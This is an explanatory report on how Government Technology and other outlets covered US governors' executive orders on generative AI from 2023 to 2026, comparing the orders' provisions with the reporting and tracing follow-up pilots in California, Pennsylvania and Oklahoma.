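# Julia Edinger's coverage of governors' executive orders on generative AI

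## Who is Julia Edinger, and why were governors issuing orders on generative AI?

Julia Edinger is a journalist at *Government Technology*, a trade magazine about the technology that U.S. state and local governments buy and run. In the second half of 2023, several governors signed executive orders on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. An executive order is a governor's written instruction to the state's executive agencies and doesn't need a vote of the legislature. Most of the 2023 orders directed people in state government to study the technology and recommend how to use it. *Government Technology* reported on several of the orders within days of their signing, for readers who might have to carry them out.

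### Edinger's post and her stories

An older Government Technology profile lists Julia Edinger as a staff writer, and by early 2026 a profile there listed her as a senior staff writer. She was covering public-sector technology before generative AI became a policy concern. In January 2022 she and her colleague Zack Quaintance shared a byline on a Government Technology column about civic technology, which covered a federal digital literacy bill and Maine's new broadband authority. By the autumn of 2023 they were sharing bylines on a column about digital equity, which means fair access to the internet, devices and the skills to use them.

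On 28 September 2023, the same day as one of those columns, Government Technology published her *Translation AI Helps Bridge Language Barrier for Minnesota DVS*. The article describes a state driver and vehicle office that used AI translation to serve people who do not speak English. It presents AI as a way to bring a public service to more people, a subject close to that of the columns.

According to Government Technology's staff page, the magazine's readers are managers, elected officials, chief information officers (CIOs, the officials who head a government's technology) and technology staff at all levels of government. NASCIO, the association of state CIOs, reported in *Generating Opportunity* (2024) that one of its members' most common questions was what other states were doing with generative AI. A short news story about another state's order partly answers that question, and a document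 on the State of Georgia's digital services site links to the magazine's reports on Kansas, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Virginia.

None of the magazine's known stories on governors' AI orders has a confirmed Edinger byline. The Minnesota piece is the one confirmed story of hers on a state's use of AI from the months of the first orders, and it is about a licensing office. For the stories that do concern governors' actions, the credits stand as follows:

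- Pennsylvania and Virginia, September 2023: Government Technology's *Pennsylvania, Virginia Governors Issue AI Executive Orders*. Author not established.
- Oklahoma, 29 September 2023: Government Technology's *Oklahoma Governor Issues an Executive Order on AI*. The credit is "News Staff".
- Wisconsin, 27 October 2023: *Members Named for Wisconsin Task Force on Workforce and AI*, also "News Staff" in the Government Technology listing.
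- Several states, 30 October 2023: Government Technology's *Map* of state and local AI policies. This one is by Nikki Davidson, a data reporter and a colleague of Edinger's.
- Kansas, undated: a report on Governor Laura Kelly's statewide AI policy. Author not established.
- Virginia, October 2024: a report on the governor's AI task force, known through a notice from George Mason University, *Virginia activates its Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). Author not established.
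- California, 2026: Government Technology's *Newsom Issues New Executive Order on Generative AI*, on the magazine's Industry Insider site. Author not established.
- Maryland, 10 June 2026: Government Technology's *Maryland's New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026), on the appointment of an adviser. The credit is again the news staff.

A "News Staff" credit doesn't name the writer, so Edinger may have worked on some of these articles, but it is safer to credit the magazine. No report by her has turned up on California's September 2023 order (N-12-23) or on the orders in New Jersey, Wisconsin, Maryland, Washington, Massachusetts, Alabama and Mississippi.

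### What a governor's order can and cannot do

A governor heads the executive branch, and an executive order applies only to offices under the governor's authority. Governor Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma directed part of his order of 25 September 2023 to the heads of agencies "subject to my authority" (Oklahoma Governor's Office, 2023), which excludes the courts, the legislature and any office that answers to someone else. An order usually opens by citing its legal basis. In *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, from the Virginia Governor's Office, Governor Abigail Spanberger cited Article V of the state constitution and two sections of the state code.

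Within those limits, a governor can act quickly. Mississippi's AI order took effect as soon as Governor Tate Reeves signed it, according to WXXV's *Governor Reeves signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. A governor can also create a board, as Josh Shapiro did in Pennsylvania, and set deadlines. Stitt gave a new task force until 31 December 2023 to report, and agency heads until 1 November to each name one person to become an AI expert.

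Agencies do deliver reports on deadlines like these, at least early in a governor's term. Governor Sarah Sanders of Arkansas issued orders on her first two days in office in January 2023, asking agencies for reports within 30, 60 or 90 days. In a review carried by the State of Arkansas (2023) portal, the news outlet Talk Business & Politics checked three of the major orders and found that the two agencies and the inspector general's office responsible had all reported on time. The review's findings don't show whether the reports were good or whether anyone acted on them.

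A governor cannot pass a statute by executive order. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois used both a statute and an order in 2026. That summer he signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to disclose and reduce risks and to undergo yearly independent audits. On 22 September he signed an order creating an AI Cabinet, a group of outside experts who will advise the state on risks and on responding to AI-related incidents, according to the press release in Miller (2026), *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*. An order can still affect companies indirectly, through what the state buys. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, pointed out in *A Blueprint for the Future* that firms selling certain AI products to government would have to meet new purchasing standards.

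Davidson, in her map for Government Technology, described the orders as a way to bypass legislators, which she said governors usually do only in public health emergencies and disasters. That seems too strong. Sanders's orders dealt with routine administrative matters, and the Arkansas inspector general's inventory of past orders went back to Winthrop Rockefeller, who was governor in the late 1960s. A governor who asks agencies to form a committee and write a report is using powers the office already has. Davidson is more convincing when she notes that legislators in several states had tried to set up AI task forces by bill, and that many of those bills got little further than their introduction. Issuing an order was a quicker way to create the same committee.

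A governor can issue an order in a day, but a successor can undo it just as quickly. The clearest example is at the federal level, where President Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office in January 2025 and signed his own three days later. The news site Route Fifty reported in *States must 'keep delivering' amid new Trump AI order* (2025) that state and local governments had built much of their approach on the federal guidance. Virginia has had a milder change. Governor Glenn Youngkin signed an executive directive on AI in September 2023 (a directive is similar to an order, and news reports grouped the two together). Three years later Spanberger, the new governor, created her own AI task force.

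### Why governors acted in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and state employees began trying it before they had a policy on its use. When state CIOs met at NASCIO's midyear conference in 2023, most conversations came back to generative AI. NASCIO recalled that the free public tools were only a few months old and already changing how people worked. In the association's survey that year, 53% of responding CIOs expected generative AI to be the most important emerging technology of the next three to five years, and another 20% named AI and machine learning more broadly. But one panelist quoted in Route Fifty's *States wrestle with AI-driven future* (2023) complained that the IT community still had not worked out how generative AI differs from older kinds of AI.

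State governments therefore had a management problem that the federal government was not about to solve. In September 2023 the Senate was holding its first listening session on how it might regulate AI. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Fortune* that month that states and cities were doing much more. Davidson cited a National Conference of State Legislatures tally showing that at least 25 states had introduced AI bills in 2023 and 15 had adopted resolutions or enacted legislation. But some of these measures, such as North Dakota's, which established that an AI is not a person, did not help an agency head decide whether staff could use a chatbot.

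Governors of both parties gave much the same reasons. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, wanted to capture the technology's benefits, guard against its harms, and keep California ahead in an industry based there, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023). Youngkin, a Republican, cited both opportunity and public protection in the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Directive on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Stitt, also a Republican, emphasized efficiency more and spoke of using AI to find and remove duplicate regulations. Governor Kay Ivey of Alabama told her legislature in 2024 that she would not "preach like I know a lick about AI", but that a new technology could be dangerous if used carelessly, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence*.

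Some governors may also have been following California's example. When Newsom signed his order on 6 September 2023, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, said it could influence other states (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?*, 2023). Shapiro and Youngkin signed theirs two weeks later, and Stitt followed on 25 September. The timing fits West's prediction, but two weeks is a short time to draft an order from scratch, and staff in those states had probably begun before California acted.

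### Maine's ban

Maine, by contrast, began with a ban. On 21 June 2023, before any of these orders, the state's technology agency, MaineIT, ordered executive branch agencies to keep generative AI off every device on the state network for at least six months. According to Davidson's map for Government Technology, the ban covered ChatGPT and other software that generates images, music, computer code, simulated voices or art. Chatbots that MaineIT had already approved were exempt. MaineIT said the ban would give it time to do a "holistic risk assessment" and write policies.

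Other states also wanted risk assessments, but Maine's agencies had to stop using generative AI until the assessment was done, while most governors who signed orders let use continue during the study. Kansas took a middle course. Its policy, dated 31 July 2023, less than six weeks after Maine's ban, let agencies use generative AI but required a person to review the output. Staff could not enter confidential state data or rely on generative AI alone for a final decision. A ban delays the benefits and may lead curious employees to use the technology on their own phones, while allowing use from the start means some mistakes happen before the rules exist.

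Maine followed its pause with a task force on AI, which Governor Janet Mills created by executive order in December 2024. The task force's report was due by 31 October 2025. Its assignment included finding the most promising uses of AI for state agencies and towns, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order Establishing Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*.

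### From eight states to fourteen

Davidson counted six states whose governors had announced orders between August and 30 October 2023: California, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin. By December the Future of Privacy Forum counted eight, adding Kansas and Oregon. In April 2025 the National Governors Association counted at least fourteen in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*.

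These totals are not quite comparable because only one includes Kansas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Exec Order Comparison Chart* (2023) lists the state for a policy memo from its technology office, which the governor had directed to apply across the executive branch. The governors' association leaves Kansas out of its fourteen. Without Kansas, the forum's figure for 2023 is seven, and all seven states are on the 2025 list, along with Alabama, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Mississippi, Rhode Island and Washington. On this basis, the number of states doubled in about sixteen months.

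Maryland was early among the newcomers. Governor Wes Moore signed its order on 8 January 2024, according to the National Governors Association's *State Resource List on AI* (2024), and Washington's order followed later that month, as PBS reported in *Washington state to develop guidelines for agencies using generative artificial intelligence*. Govern For America, which interviewed state technology leaders for *AI x Talent* (2025), found that at least thirty-two states had formed AI task forces since ChatGPT's launch. That figure is much larger than the number of governors' orders, but the two are compatible because legislatures can also create task forces.

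Utah and Illinois, neither of which was on the 2025 list, issued orders in 2026. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah signed one on what he calls a "pro-human" approach to AI in state agencies, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026), and Pritzker signed the Illinois order in September. Teale (2026) reported in *Governors take major actions on AI* that in the same month Newsom signed an order meant to strengthen oversight of AI, and Spanberger signed one mostly about data centers. Concerns had widened since the 2023 orders, which dealt mainly with how state employees should use AI. Spanberger's task force is to respond to risks that she blames on the companies developing the technology.

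## What did the orders require, and how were they reported?

Newsom, Shapiro, Youngkin and Stitt signed their orders within 19 days of one another in September 2023, and all four gave state government roughly the same task of finding out where AI could help, what could go wrong, and what rules staff should follow. The orders differ a good deal in how precisely they specify who does what by when. California's has a schedule running to January 2025, while Pennsylvania's has no delivery dates. News stories announcing the orders often left out these details, which officials carrying out an order need more than the governor's reasons for signing it.

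### California's N-12-23

The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) has seven numbered parts, and most of them carry a date:

- 5 November 2023, 60 days after signing: a report to the governor on the most promising uses of generative AI and on its risks. A senior manager in each agency also had to submit an inventory of its current high-risk uses.
- January 2024: guidelines on buying and using generative AI, and on the training staff would need.
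- March 2024: an analysis of threats to the state's energy infrastructure, and test environments for pilots.
- July 2024: training for state workers, and guidelines for judging how a tool might affect vulnerable communities. Agencies also had to consider pilot projects by this date.
- January 2025: updated contract terms, and criteria for measuring the effect of generative AI on the state workforce.

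Newsom told the agencies writing the 60-day report to focus their discussion of risks on high-risk uses of generative AI, such as making a "consequential decision" about access to essential goods and services. Deciding who gets a benefit would be one example.

For the energy analysis, two centers in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, one for cybersecurity and one for threat assessment, had to study how generative AI could endanger critical energy infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. They would give the governor a classified briefing and then publish any recommendations they could without revealing secrets. Those recommendations had to explain how to test and monitor AI systems and keep them under "effective human control".

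Companies would feel the order mainly through purchasing. The January 2024 guidelines had to cover safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and notice to people that AI had produced the material in front of them. The July guidelines would add the effects on vulnerable communities, and officials then had until January 2025 to work both sets into the state's contract terms. Newsom asked for the procurement guidelines to build on two federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. (The order gets that institute's name wrong, and the governor's press release repeats the mistake.)

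The order requires less of agencies on pilots, which are limited trials meant to inform a decision on wider use. The California Department of Technology had to set up "sandboxes", or approved environments for testing tools, but agencies only had to "consider" running a pilot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) overstates this provision by listing it as agencies "should conduct pilots". Any pilot had to measure whether the tool improved residents' experience of state services and whether it helped employees do their jobs. The university provision is also loosely worded. The governor's business office had to "pursue" a formal partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, and work with them on a joint summit in 2024.

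No Government Technology story on N-12-23 has turned up. In its press release, the California Governor's Office described most of the order's provisions but gave a date only for the summit. It left out the inventory of high-risk uses and the 2025 contract update. The Los Angeles Times reported the 60-day and January 2024 deadlines on the day of the signing.

StateScoop, a trade outlet that competes with Government Technology, wrote that agencies would assess how AI could affect California's energy usage, but the order asks only about threats to energy infrastructure. StateScoop's reporter, Fox-Sowell, also noted in *California Gov. Newsome Orders Study of Generative AI Use in State Government* (2023) that the order specified no new regulations or spending, a point the press release left out. The other three governors' orders didn't include a budget either.

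### Pennsylvania's 2023-19

Shapiro relied on a standing committee more than on deadlines. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (2023) creates a twelve-member Generative AI Governing Board that must meet monthly. Its members are five of the governor's senior staff; the secretary of administration, who chairs the board; the state's chiefs of information technology, information security, data, and privacy; and the deputy secretaries for procurement and for workforce development. Any member can send a designee.

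When an agency asks to use a generative AI tool, the Governing Board reviews the tool for bias and security, checks the proposed use against a list of core values, and makes a recommendation. The board has little direct power. It advises the Office of Administration, which runs the state's technology and human resources and writes the policies.

The ten core values are privacy, transparency, accuracy, safety and security, equity and fairness, proportionality, innovation, adaptability, employee empowerment, and keeping to the agency's mission. Several contain duties. Under accuracy, agencies must confirm that the AI produces accurate and verifiable information. Under transparency, they must disclose the use of AI in public-facing services and say what bias testing they did, "if any". That qualifier weakens the rule, although the equity value separately includes an instruction to test for bias.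 Under proportionality, by contrast, the Office of Administration should avoid burdening agencies unnecessarily.

The office must also give "comprehensive" training to employees who use generative AI. Shapiro set no date for the training or for any policy, so it would be hard to show that either was late.

Government Technology reported the order the next day, in a story that also covered Virginia's. The story mentioned the board, the concern with bias, the training and the Office of Administration's duty to protect data. But it places the board "under the state's Office of Administration", while the order puts it in the Governor's Office. The mistake is understandable because the secretary of administration chairs the board and the Office of Administration receives its advice. Still, an official in another state who relied on the story to copy Pennsylvania's model would have put the board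 in the wrong office.

The story also quotes the order as stating that generative AI "cannot replace human creativity or moral judgment". In AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, the passage reads "cannot and should never replace human creativity, moral judgment, or lived experiences". The magazine's version lacks "should never", which adds a rule about what the state ought to do with the technology to the claim about what it can do. AGORA's copy is unofficial and the magazine may have worked from another version, so the difference may not be the magazine's error.

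Edinger's story does not mention the disclosure rule or any of the ten values as such. It also leaves out much of the press release. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Commonwealth Use* announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, certificates for employees who learn about generative AI, and a possible two-year fellowship for graduates. The magazine ended its quotation from Shapiro just before a sentence praising Carnegie Mellon.

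Some of that trimming was sensible, since the state had promised only to "explore" the fellowship. But the release also announced that the board would first meet the following week, the only promise a reporter could have checked within days. The local report *Gov. Shapiro Creates AI Governing Board*, from North Penn Now, did list several of the values and quoted Shapiro's speech at Carnegie Mellon: "We don't want to let AI happen to us."

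### Virginia's Executive Directive 5

In the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Governor Youngkin gave nearly all the work to the Office of Regulatory Management. He directed it to work with the state's chief information officer, finish everything and deliver recommendations within 86 days, by 15 December 2023.

The directive has four headings. Under the first, on law and regulation, the office had to review privacy and intellectual property laws with the attorney general's office and recommend uniform standards for state agencies. These included technical standards for AI systems and policy standards, such as disclaimers and approval processes, for when staff could use AI. The second, on education, called for guidelines against cheating, a review of AI tutoring, and AI topics in school and college courses. Under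 the third, on modernizing state government, the office had to find good uses for AI, study its effects on state employees, and write ethical guidelines for its use in government decisions.

Under the last heading, economic development, Youngkin went well beyond office policy. He asked which jobs automation might displace and how to support the workers affected. He also asked the office to work with the state's energy department on how much more electricity AI would require. Spanberger returned to that question three years later in an order mostly about data centers.

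The Future of Privacy Forum judged Virginia's directive less strict than most of the other orders. That is fair if strictness means imposing rules on agencies, since Youngkin mostly asked for studies, plans and recommendations. But he was stricter about timing than Shapiro, whose order has no comparable deadline.

The Virginia Governor's Office press release also divides the directive into four areas, but different ones: legal protections, policy standards, IT safeguards and education. These match the standards listed in a single paragraph under the directive's first heading. The release covers pilots, economic growth and electricity in one sentence near the end, and omits the December deadline and the study of displaced jobs.

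Government Technology's passage on Virginia followed the release closely and added almost nothing to it. The magazine kept the release's four areas but left out the sentence on pilots, growth and electricity.

It also presented the areas as a sequence, with a "first phase" for the legal review and "second and third steps" for policies and safeguards, though Youngkin hadn't ordered any phases. A school official could have thought the education guidelines were a long way off, although the recommendations on them were due before Christmas.

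The story doesn't name the Office of Regulatory Management or give the deadline. Schulte (2023) reported both in *ORM, VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities*, which *Virginia Business* published on 21 September, the same day as the magazine's story.

### Oklahoma's 2023-24

The State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023) created the Governor's Task Force on Emerging Technologies, with the state's chief information officer, Joe McIntosh, in the chair. The task force would expire on 31 December, the day its report was due. Its members would serve without pay, and it had five subjects:

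- principles and values for the state's use of AI
- a governance framework
- education and training for current and future workers
- better government services
- greater government efficiency

Stitt described the second of these, the framework, in far more detail than the rest. It had to cover how the state would handle data for AI, develop and test models, monitor them for performance, bias and security weaknesses, and involve humans in overseeing them. The last two subjects, services and efficiency, get three words each, so the task force had to decide what would count as an improvement in either. Stitt also required two committees, one on AI in education and another on commerce and the workforce.

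Each agency head also had to name an employee to become an AI expert by 1 November, a requirement that the Future of Privacy Forum found in no other state order. Five weeks after Stitt signed, Biden's executive order similarly required federal agencies to designate chief AI officers, but as a formal post. Stitt's order adds the duty to an existing job and provides no training, budget or definition of expertise.

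Government Technology gave a fuller account of this order than of the two a week earlier. Its story includes all five subjects, the chair, the office providing staff, and both deadlines. It also discusses the order alongside Pennsylvania's and Virginia's and mentions the debate over federal regulation, but it doesn't mention California's order.

Stitt's order gave the task force 11 members: eight people he listed by name or office and three at-large members. The magazine's account is misleading because it reported 11 members from different state departments and said the governor would "also appoint three at-large members", which suggests a total of 14. It was also wrong to say that the 11 came from state departments, since two of them are the leaders of the state senate and house or their designees.

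The magazine also named only the governor as the recipient of the report, which had to go to the two legislative leaders too. Their omission matters because an AI policy that needs a statute has to go through them. The magazine also left out the opening claim in Stitt's order that Oklahoma's technology staff were already using AI, for tasks from case management to constituent services. Officials in other states who knew that could have asked Oklahoma how it was going without waiting for the task force.

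### Short notices and the governor's framing

Government Technology's two stories cover three orders, so Pennsylvania and Virginia have a row each in this comparison.

| State | Responsible body named | Deadline given | Spending mentioned | Source outside the governor's office quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Yes, but placed in the wrong office | No; the order sets none | No | No |
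| Virginia | No | No; the directive's was 15 December 2023 | No | No |
| Oklahoma | Yes, with its chair | Yes: 1 November and 31 December 2023 | No | No |

Notices like these can help a chief information officer in another state, who wants to know within the week that Oklahoma has acted, roughly how, and whom to call. Neither story runs much beyond 400 words. A longer analysis would have had little to cover, because nobody had yet written a guideline or run a pilot under the orders. MeriTalk, another trade outlet, published its own notice on the Pennsylvania and Virginia orders the following week and quoted the same statement from Youngkin.

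The objection to writing a notice from a press release is that it repeats the governor's view of what matters. Quotations from the two governors and their documents fill about half of the Pennsylvania–Virginia story. Its summary line, that both orders "seek to create a more solid foundation", takes the governors' aims at face value. The Oklahoma story quotes Stitt only once, but it reports, without an example, his suggestion that AI could "root out inefficiencies". The Virginia passage served readers worst, because the magazine followed the release's outline of the directive and left out the deadline, the office in charge and the questions about jobs and electricity.

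Quoting an outsider wouldn't necessarily have improved the coverage. The Los Angeles Times quoted Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who called California's order comprehensive and described the state as a longtime trendsetter. Both remarks were praise, and the deadlines in that article were more useful to anyone who had to follow the order.

The Virginia passage left out the deadline and the office, so its readers didn't know when to ask for anything. Those details would have fit in one sentence, as would the fact that the order came with no money. The Oklahoma story is the better of the magazine's two, even with its wrong head count, and it is no longer than the other. Its writer had evidently read the order, and its readers knew to ask for a report at the end of December. So the objection is strong against notices that go no further than the press release, but it isn't much of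 an argument against brevity.

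## Were the orders carried out, and did the reporting check?

California, Pennsylvania and Oklahoma produced most of the documents their governors had asked for, though California's often came months late. Virginia adopted standards soon after its deadline. There is much less evidence that services improved or risks fell. Most of it comes from the states themselves, and the most detailed account, Pennsylvania's report on its ChatGPT trial, relies on employees' own estimates of the time they saved. Government Technology followed up on California and Pennsylvania but mostly repeated what officials told it. None of its known follow-up stories has a confirmed Edinger byline. No follow-up on Oklahoma has turned up, though one may exist.

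### California's reports and trials

Newsom's 2023 order set a schedule, so its products are fairly easy to check. The state lists them by month on two web pages, the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* and the State of California's *Reports*.

| Product | Due | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | 5 November 2023 | November 2023 |
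| Guidelines on buying, using and training | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Criteria for judging effects on the workforce | January 2025 | July 2025 |

The first report, the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of GenAI* (2023), was nearly on time. The state released the 34-page document on a Tuesday, according to KTVU's *California report highlights benefits and risks of generative AI use*. The first Tuesday that November was the 7th, so the public got it at least two days late, although Newsom may have had it sooner. In July 2024, the month the order had set for staff training, the state also published a report on preparing its workforce for generative AI. Neither web page gives the number of employees trained.

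Neither page includes the recommendations on threats to energy infrastructure or the agencies' inventories of high-risk uses. Officials may have completed both without publishing them, since part of the energy work was classified and the order didn't require agencies to publish their inventories.

The order asked agencies only to consider pilots, but the state went ahead with several. In May 2024 it chose companies whose tools state workers would test for six months, and paid each company $1, as Fortune (2024) reported. An administration spokesperson said all the tools were low risk because they didn't handle confidential or personal information. The risk level matters because the guidelines on vulnerable communities were still seven months away.

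The Department of Tax and Fee Administration wanted a tool to help its call center staff search tax reference material. It picked two vendors, Ignyte Group and SymSoft Solutions, according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). Only SymSoft appears in the agreement that Newsom announced on 29 April 2025, and the announcement gives no reason for the choice.

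*Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, describes that agreement and two others. SymSoft's tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, searches more than 16,000 pages of tax material. The other two agreements were for the state transportation department. Accenture would use a Microsoft service to predict traffic bottlenecks, and Deloitte would use Google's Gemini to find dangerous stretches of road, including places where people were nearly injured.

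The governor's office gave no figures showing that the tools shortened calls, eased traffic or reduced crashes. It said the tax department normally moves 280 extra employees to the call center at peak times, but that figure doesn't show whether the tool reduced the need for them. The state may have measured the effects during the ten-month call center trial, as the 2023 order required of any pilot, but it left the results out of the announcement. It signed these agreements three months before it published *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025), which contains the criteria departments are supposed to use to evaluate such projects.

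Government Technology's *California Governor Details Expansion of State's GenAI Use* covered the agreements. Eyragon Eidam, managing editor of the magazine's sister site Industry Insider — California, wrote the story from the press release and Newsom's press conference. He connected the agreements to the 2023 order and the May 2024 trials, which helps readers follow the program over time. But he quoted nobody outside the administration and didn't report whether the call center trial had shortened calls. He also left out a union's request, included in the release, that workers have a say in how the state uses these tools.

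### California's 2026 order on vendors

Newsom signed a second order on generative AI on 30 March 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) uses the state's purchasing power to influence companies. It gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The Government Operations Agency had the same deadline for recommending ways to keep the state from contracting with firms that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

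Other tasks with the same deadline would be easier for outsiders to verify:

- guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video
- a toolkit to help agencies collect less personal data
- a pilot website or app that organizes state services around events such as starting a business or recovering from a disaster
- access for employees to approved generative AI tools

Eidam's announcement story, which Government Technology ran on Industry Insider, listed nearly all of these tasks with their deadline. It is more useful than the magazine's 2023 notice on Virginia because a reader could have used it as a checklist. Its one mistake was to say the agencies would create the website or app within 120 days, when Newsom had asked for a pilot.

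The 120 days ended on 28 July 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). It is still unknown whether the departments delivered the required work. On that day the state's reports page listed nothing from the March order. In September Newsom signed another order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its opening lists the guidelines, reports and pilots that came out of the 2023 order, but only the instructions from the March order. That could mean the work was late, but the vendor recommendations were addressed to the governor, who didn't have to publish them. No follow-up story on the deadline has turned up.

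In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considers burdensome, which could have complicated this approach. According to Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation*, the order sets up a task force to challenge such laws in court, threatens to withhold some broadband money from states that have them, and calls for a federal law to override them. The proposed law would leave in place lawful state rules on a government's own purchase and use of AI, the subject of most of the governors' orders. California's vendor certifications seem to qualify too, although Newsom openly meant them to change how companies behave. Because the exemption applies to the proposed federal law, it is less clear how far it would protect a state from the lawsuits or the loss of funds.

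### Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot

Pennsylvania's Office of Administration published a policy on generative AI less than a week after Shapiro signed his order, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *One Year After Governor Shapiro Signed Executive Order*. Shapiro's office had promised that the governing board would first meet the week after the signing, in late September 2023, but the Commonwealth's *Timeline of AI Milestones* puts that meeting in October.

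The order had also promised "comprehensive" training for employees who use generative AI. In the first year, the state added only an overview of the subject to its mandatory security training. Fuller courses came through an agreement with InnovateUS, a training provider, in December 2024.

The state's largest early project was a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations. It ran from March 2024 to March 2025 with 175 employees from 14 agencies. The state paid $108,000 for licenses, training and support (Spotlight PA, 2025), or about $617 per participant.

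The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the trial worked. The state invited everyone in the Office of Administration to volunteer, and staff picked a first group with a range of jobs. Four more groups joined from August 2024, some of them from other agencies. Participants answered a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end, and researchers invited them to weekly focus groups. Of the 175 participants, 136 gave feedback. About 85% of participants called the experience positive.

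In the best-known result, from the final survey, participants estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes a day while spending 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. Nobody timed the same tasks with and without the tool, or compared participants with similar employees working without it.

The figure is also hard to interpret. Ninety-five minutes is about a fifth of a 7.5-hour working day, yet the report classes 48% of participants as sporadic users. These numbers are easier to reconcile if participants were estimating the time they saved on days when they used the tool. An earlier result from the same pilot, 105 minutes, explicitly referred to the day an employee had last used ChatGPT. Multiplying 95 minutes by every working day in the year could therefore exaggerate the benefit considerably.

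Relying on volunteers may have raised the estimate further, because they were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues. The report warns that their experience doesn't predict what other state employees would find. It lists 4% of participants as nonusers but says the true share is probably higher, because people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. Those people would have reported saving little time.

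The tool still had some uses. Employees used it to help cut 93 IT policies that vendors had to follow, totaling more than 500 pages, to 34. A personnel specialist built a version that could search 3,600 job descriptions when questions arose about how to classify a position. These examples are more persuasive than the average because they describe specific work, though the report doesn't give the hours saved on either.

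The state also openly reported failures. One participant who asked legal questions found that ChatGPT often cited cases that didn't exist. Others didn't know what they were allowed to upload, even though the state already had a policy. Participants expected to use the tool for an average of six kinds of task but reported half as many. The report contains no test for bias, although Shapiro had made bias one of the main things his governing board was to review.

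Government Technology covered the results twice. The first story, *Pennsylvania Shares Look at New Generative AI Pilot Program*, was a 2025 wire article from the *Times Leader* in Wilkes-Barre. It correctly stated that employees "reported" saving 95 minutes. In its later story, *Pennsylvania to Roll Out GenAI Tools Across State Workforce*, the magazine dropped that qualification and wrote that the tool had freed up 95 minutes a day "according to the pilot's findings". Spotlight PA made the same mistake. Neither of the magazine's stories mentioned that the participants were volunteers, which an official in another state would need to know before using the number in a budget request.

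The later story does contain original reporting, including an interview with the Office of Administration's communications director about training. It also shows that the state had gone beyond the pilot, with more than 3,000 workers in 35 agencies now using generative AI tools. At the Department of Human Services, AI had checked nearly 400,000 documents uploaded by residents for problems such as poor image quality, a job caseworkers used to do. That count doesn't show how often the software was right or whether anyone received benefits sooner.

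When the state announced the pilot, union leader Steve Catanese worried that it could threaten his members' jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). The state later set up a group in which Human Services managers and employees represented by the Service Employees International Union discuss how to introduce AI. In a release, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania credited the group with ideas for improving its benefits website and listed fewer errors in food assistance as one aim of those changes, not yet a result.

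### Oklahoma's task force report

Stitt's task force submitted its report on 29 December 2023, two days before its deadline. Stitt had not defined his goal of greater efficiency, and the task force took it partly to mean fewer employees. According to StateScoop's *Oklahoma AI task force recommends government workforce reduction in final report*, the group recommended cutting "redundant" government positions, noting that federal, state and local government employed 21% of Oklahoma's workforce at a time of low unemployment. It is unclear whether the state has cut any jobs because of AI.

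The state did act on another recommendation, though slowly. The task force wanted a new official to oversee the state's AI systems, lead its AI strategy and chair an oversight committee. On 21 November 2025, almost 23 months later, the state gave the job to Tai Phan, already its chief technology officer. The State of Oklahoma's *Tai Phan announced as State Chief AI and Technology Officer* (2025) presents the appointment as fulfilling the recommendation. But Phan kept the technology post, so if the task force wanted someone to work on AI full time, the appointment fulfills the recommendation only in part.

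Since then, OMES, the agency that runs Oklahoma's central administrative services, has reminded other agencies to tell Phan early about any purchase involving AI and to include him in the process. This is the clearest sign that the 2023 report changed how agencies work. The state also has an AI policy and a guidance page for agencies, *Enabling Accountable Innovation for Public Value*. No information was found about the AI experts whom agency heads had to name by 1 November 2023.

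Other trade outlets followed the story. StateScoop's *Oklahoma names state's first AI chief* provided a follow-up check by connecting the appointment to the task force's report. It also listed Georgia, Montana, New York, Texas and Vermont as states with similar posts. Route Fifty's *How Oklahoma has embraced 'accountable innovation'* (2026) was more generous, describing Oklahoma as one of the first states to appoint a chief AI officer.

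### Virginia's standards and new task force

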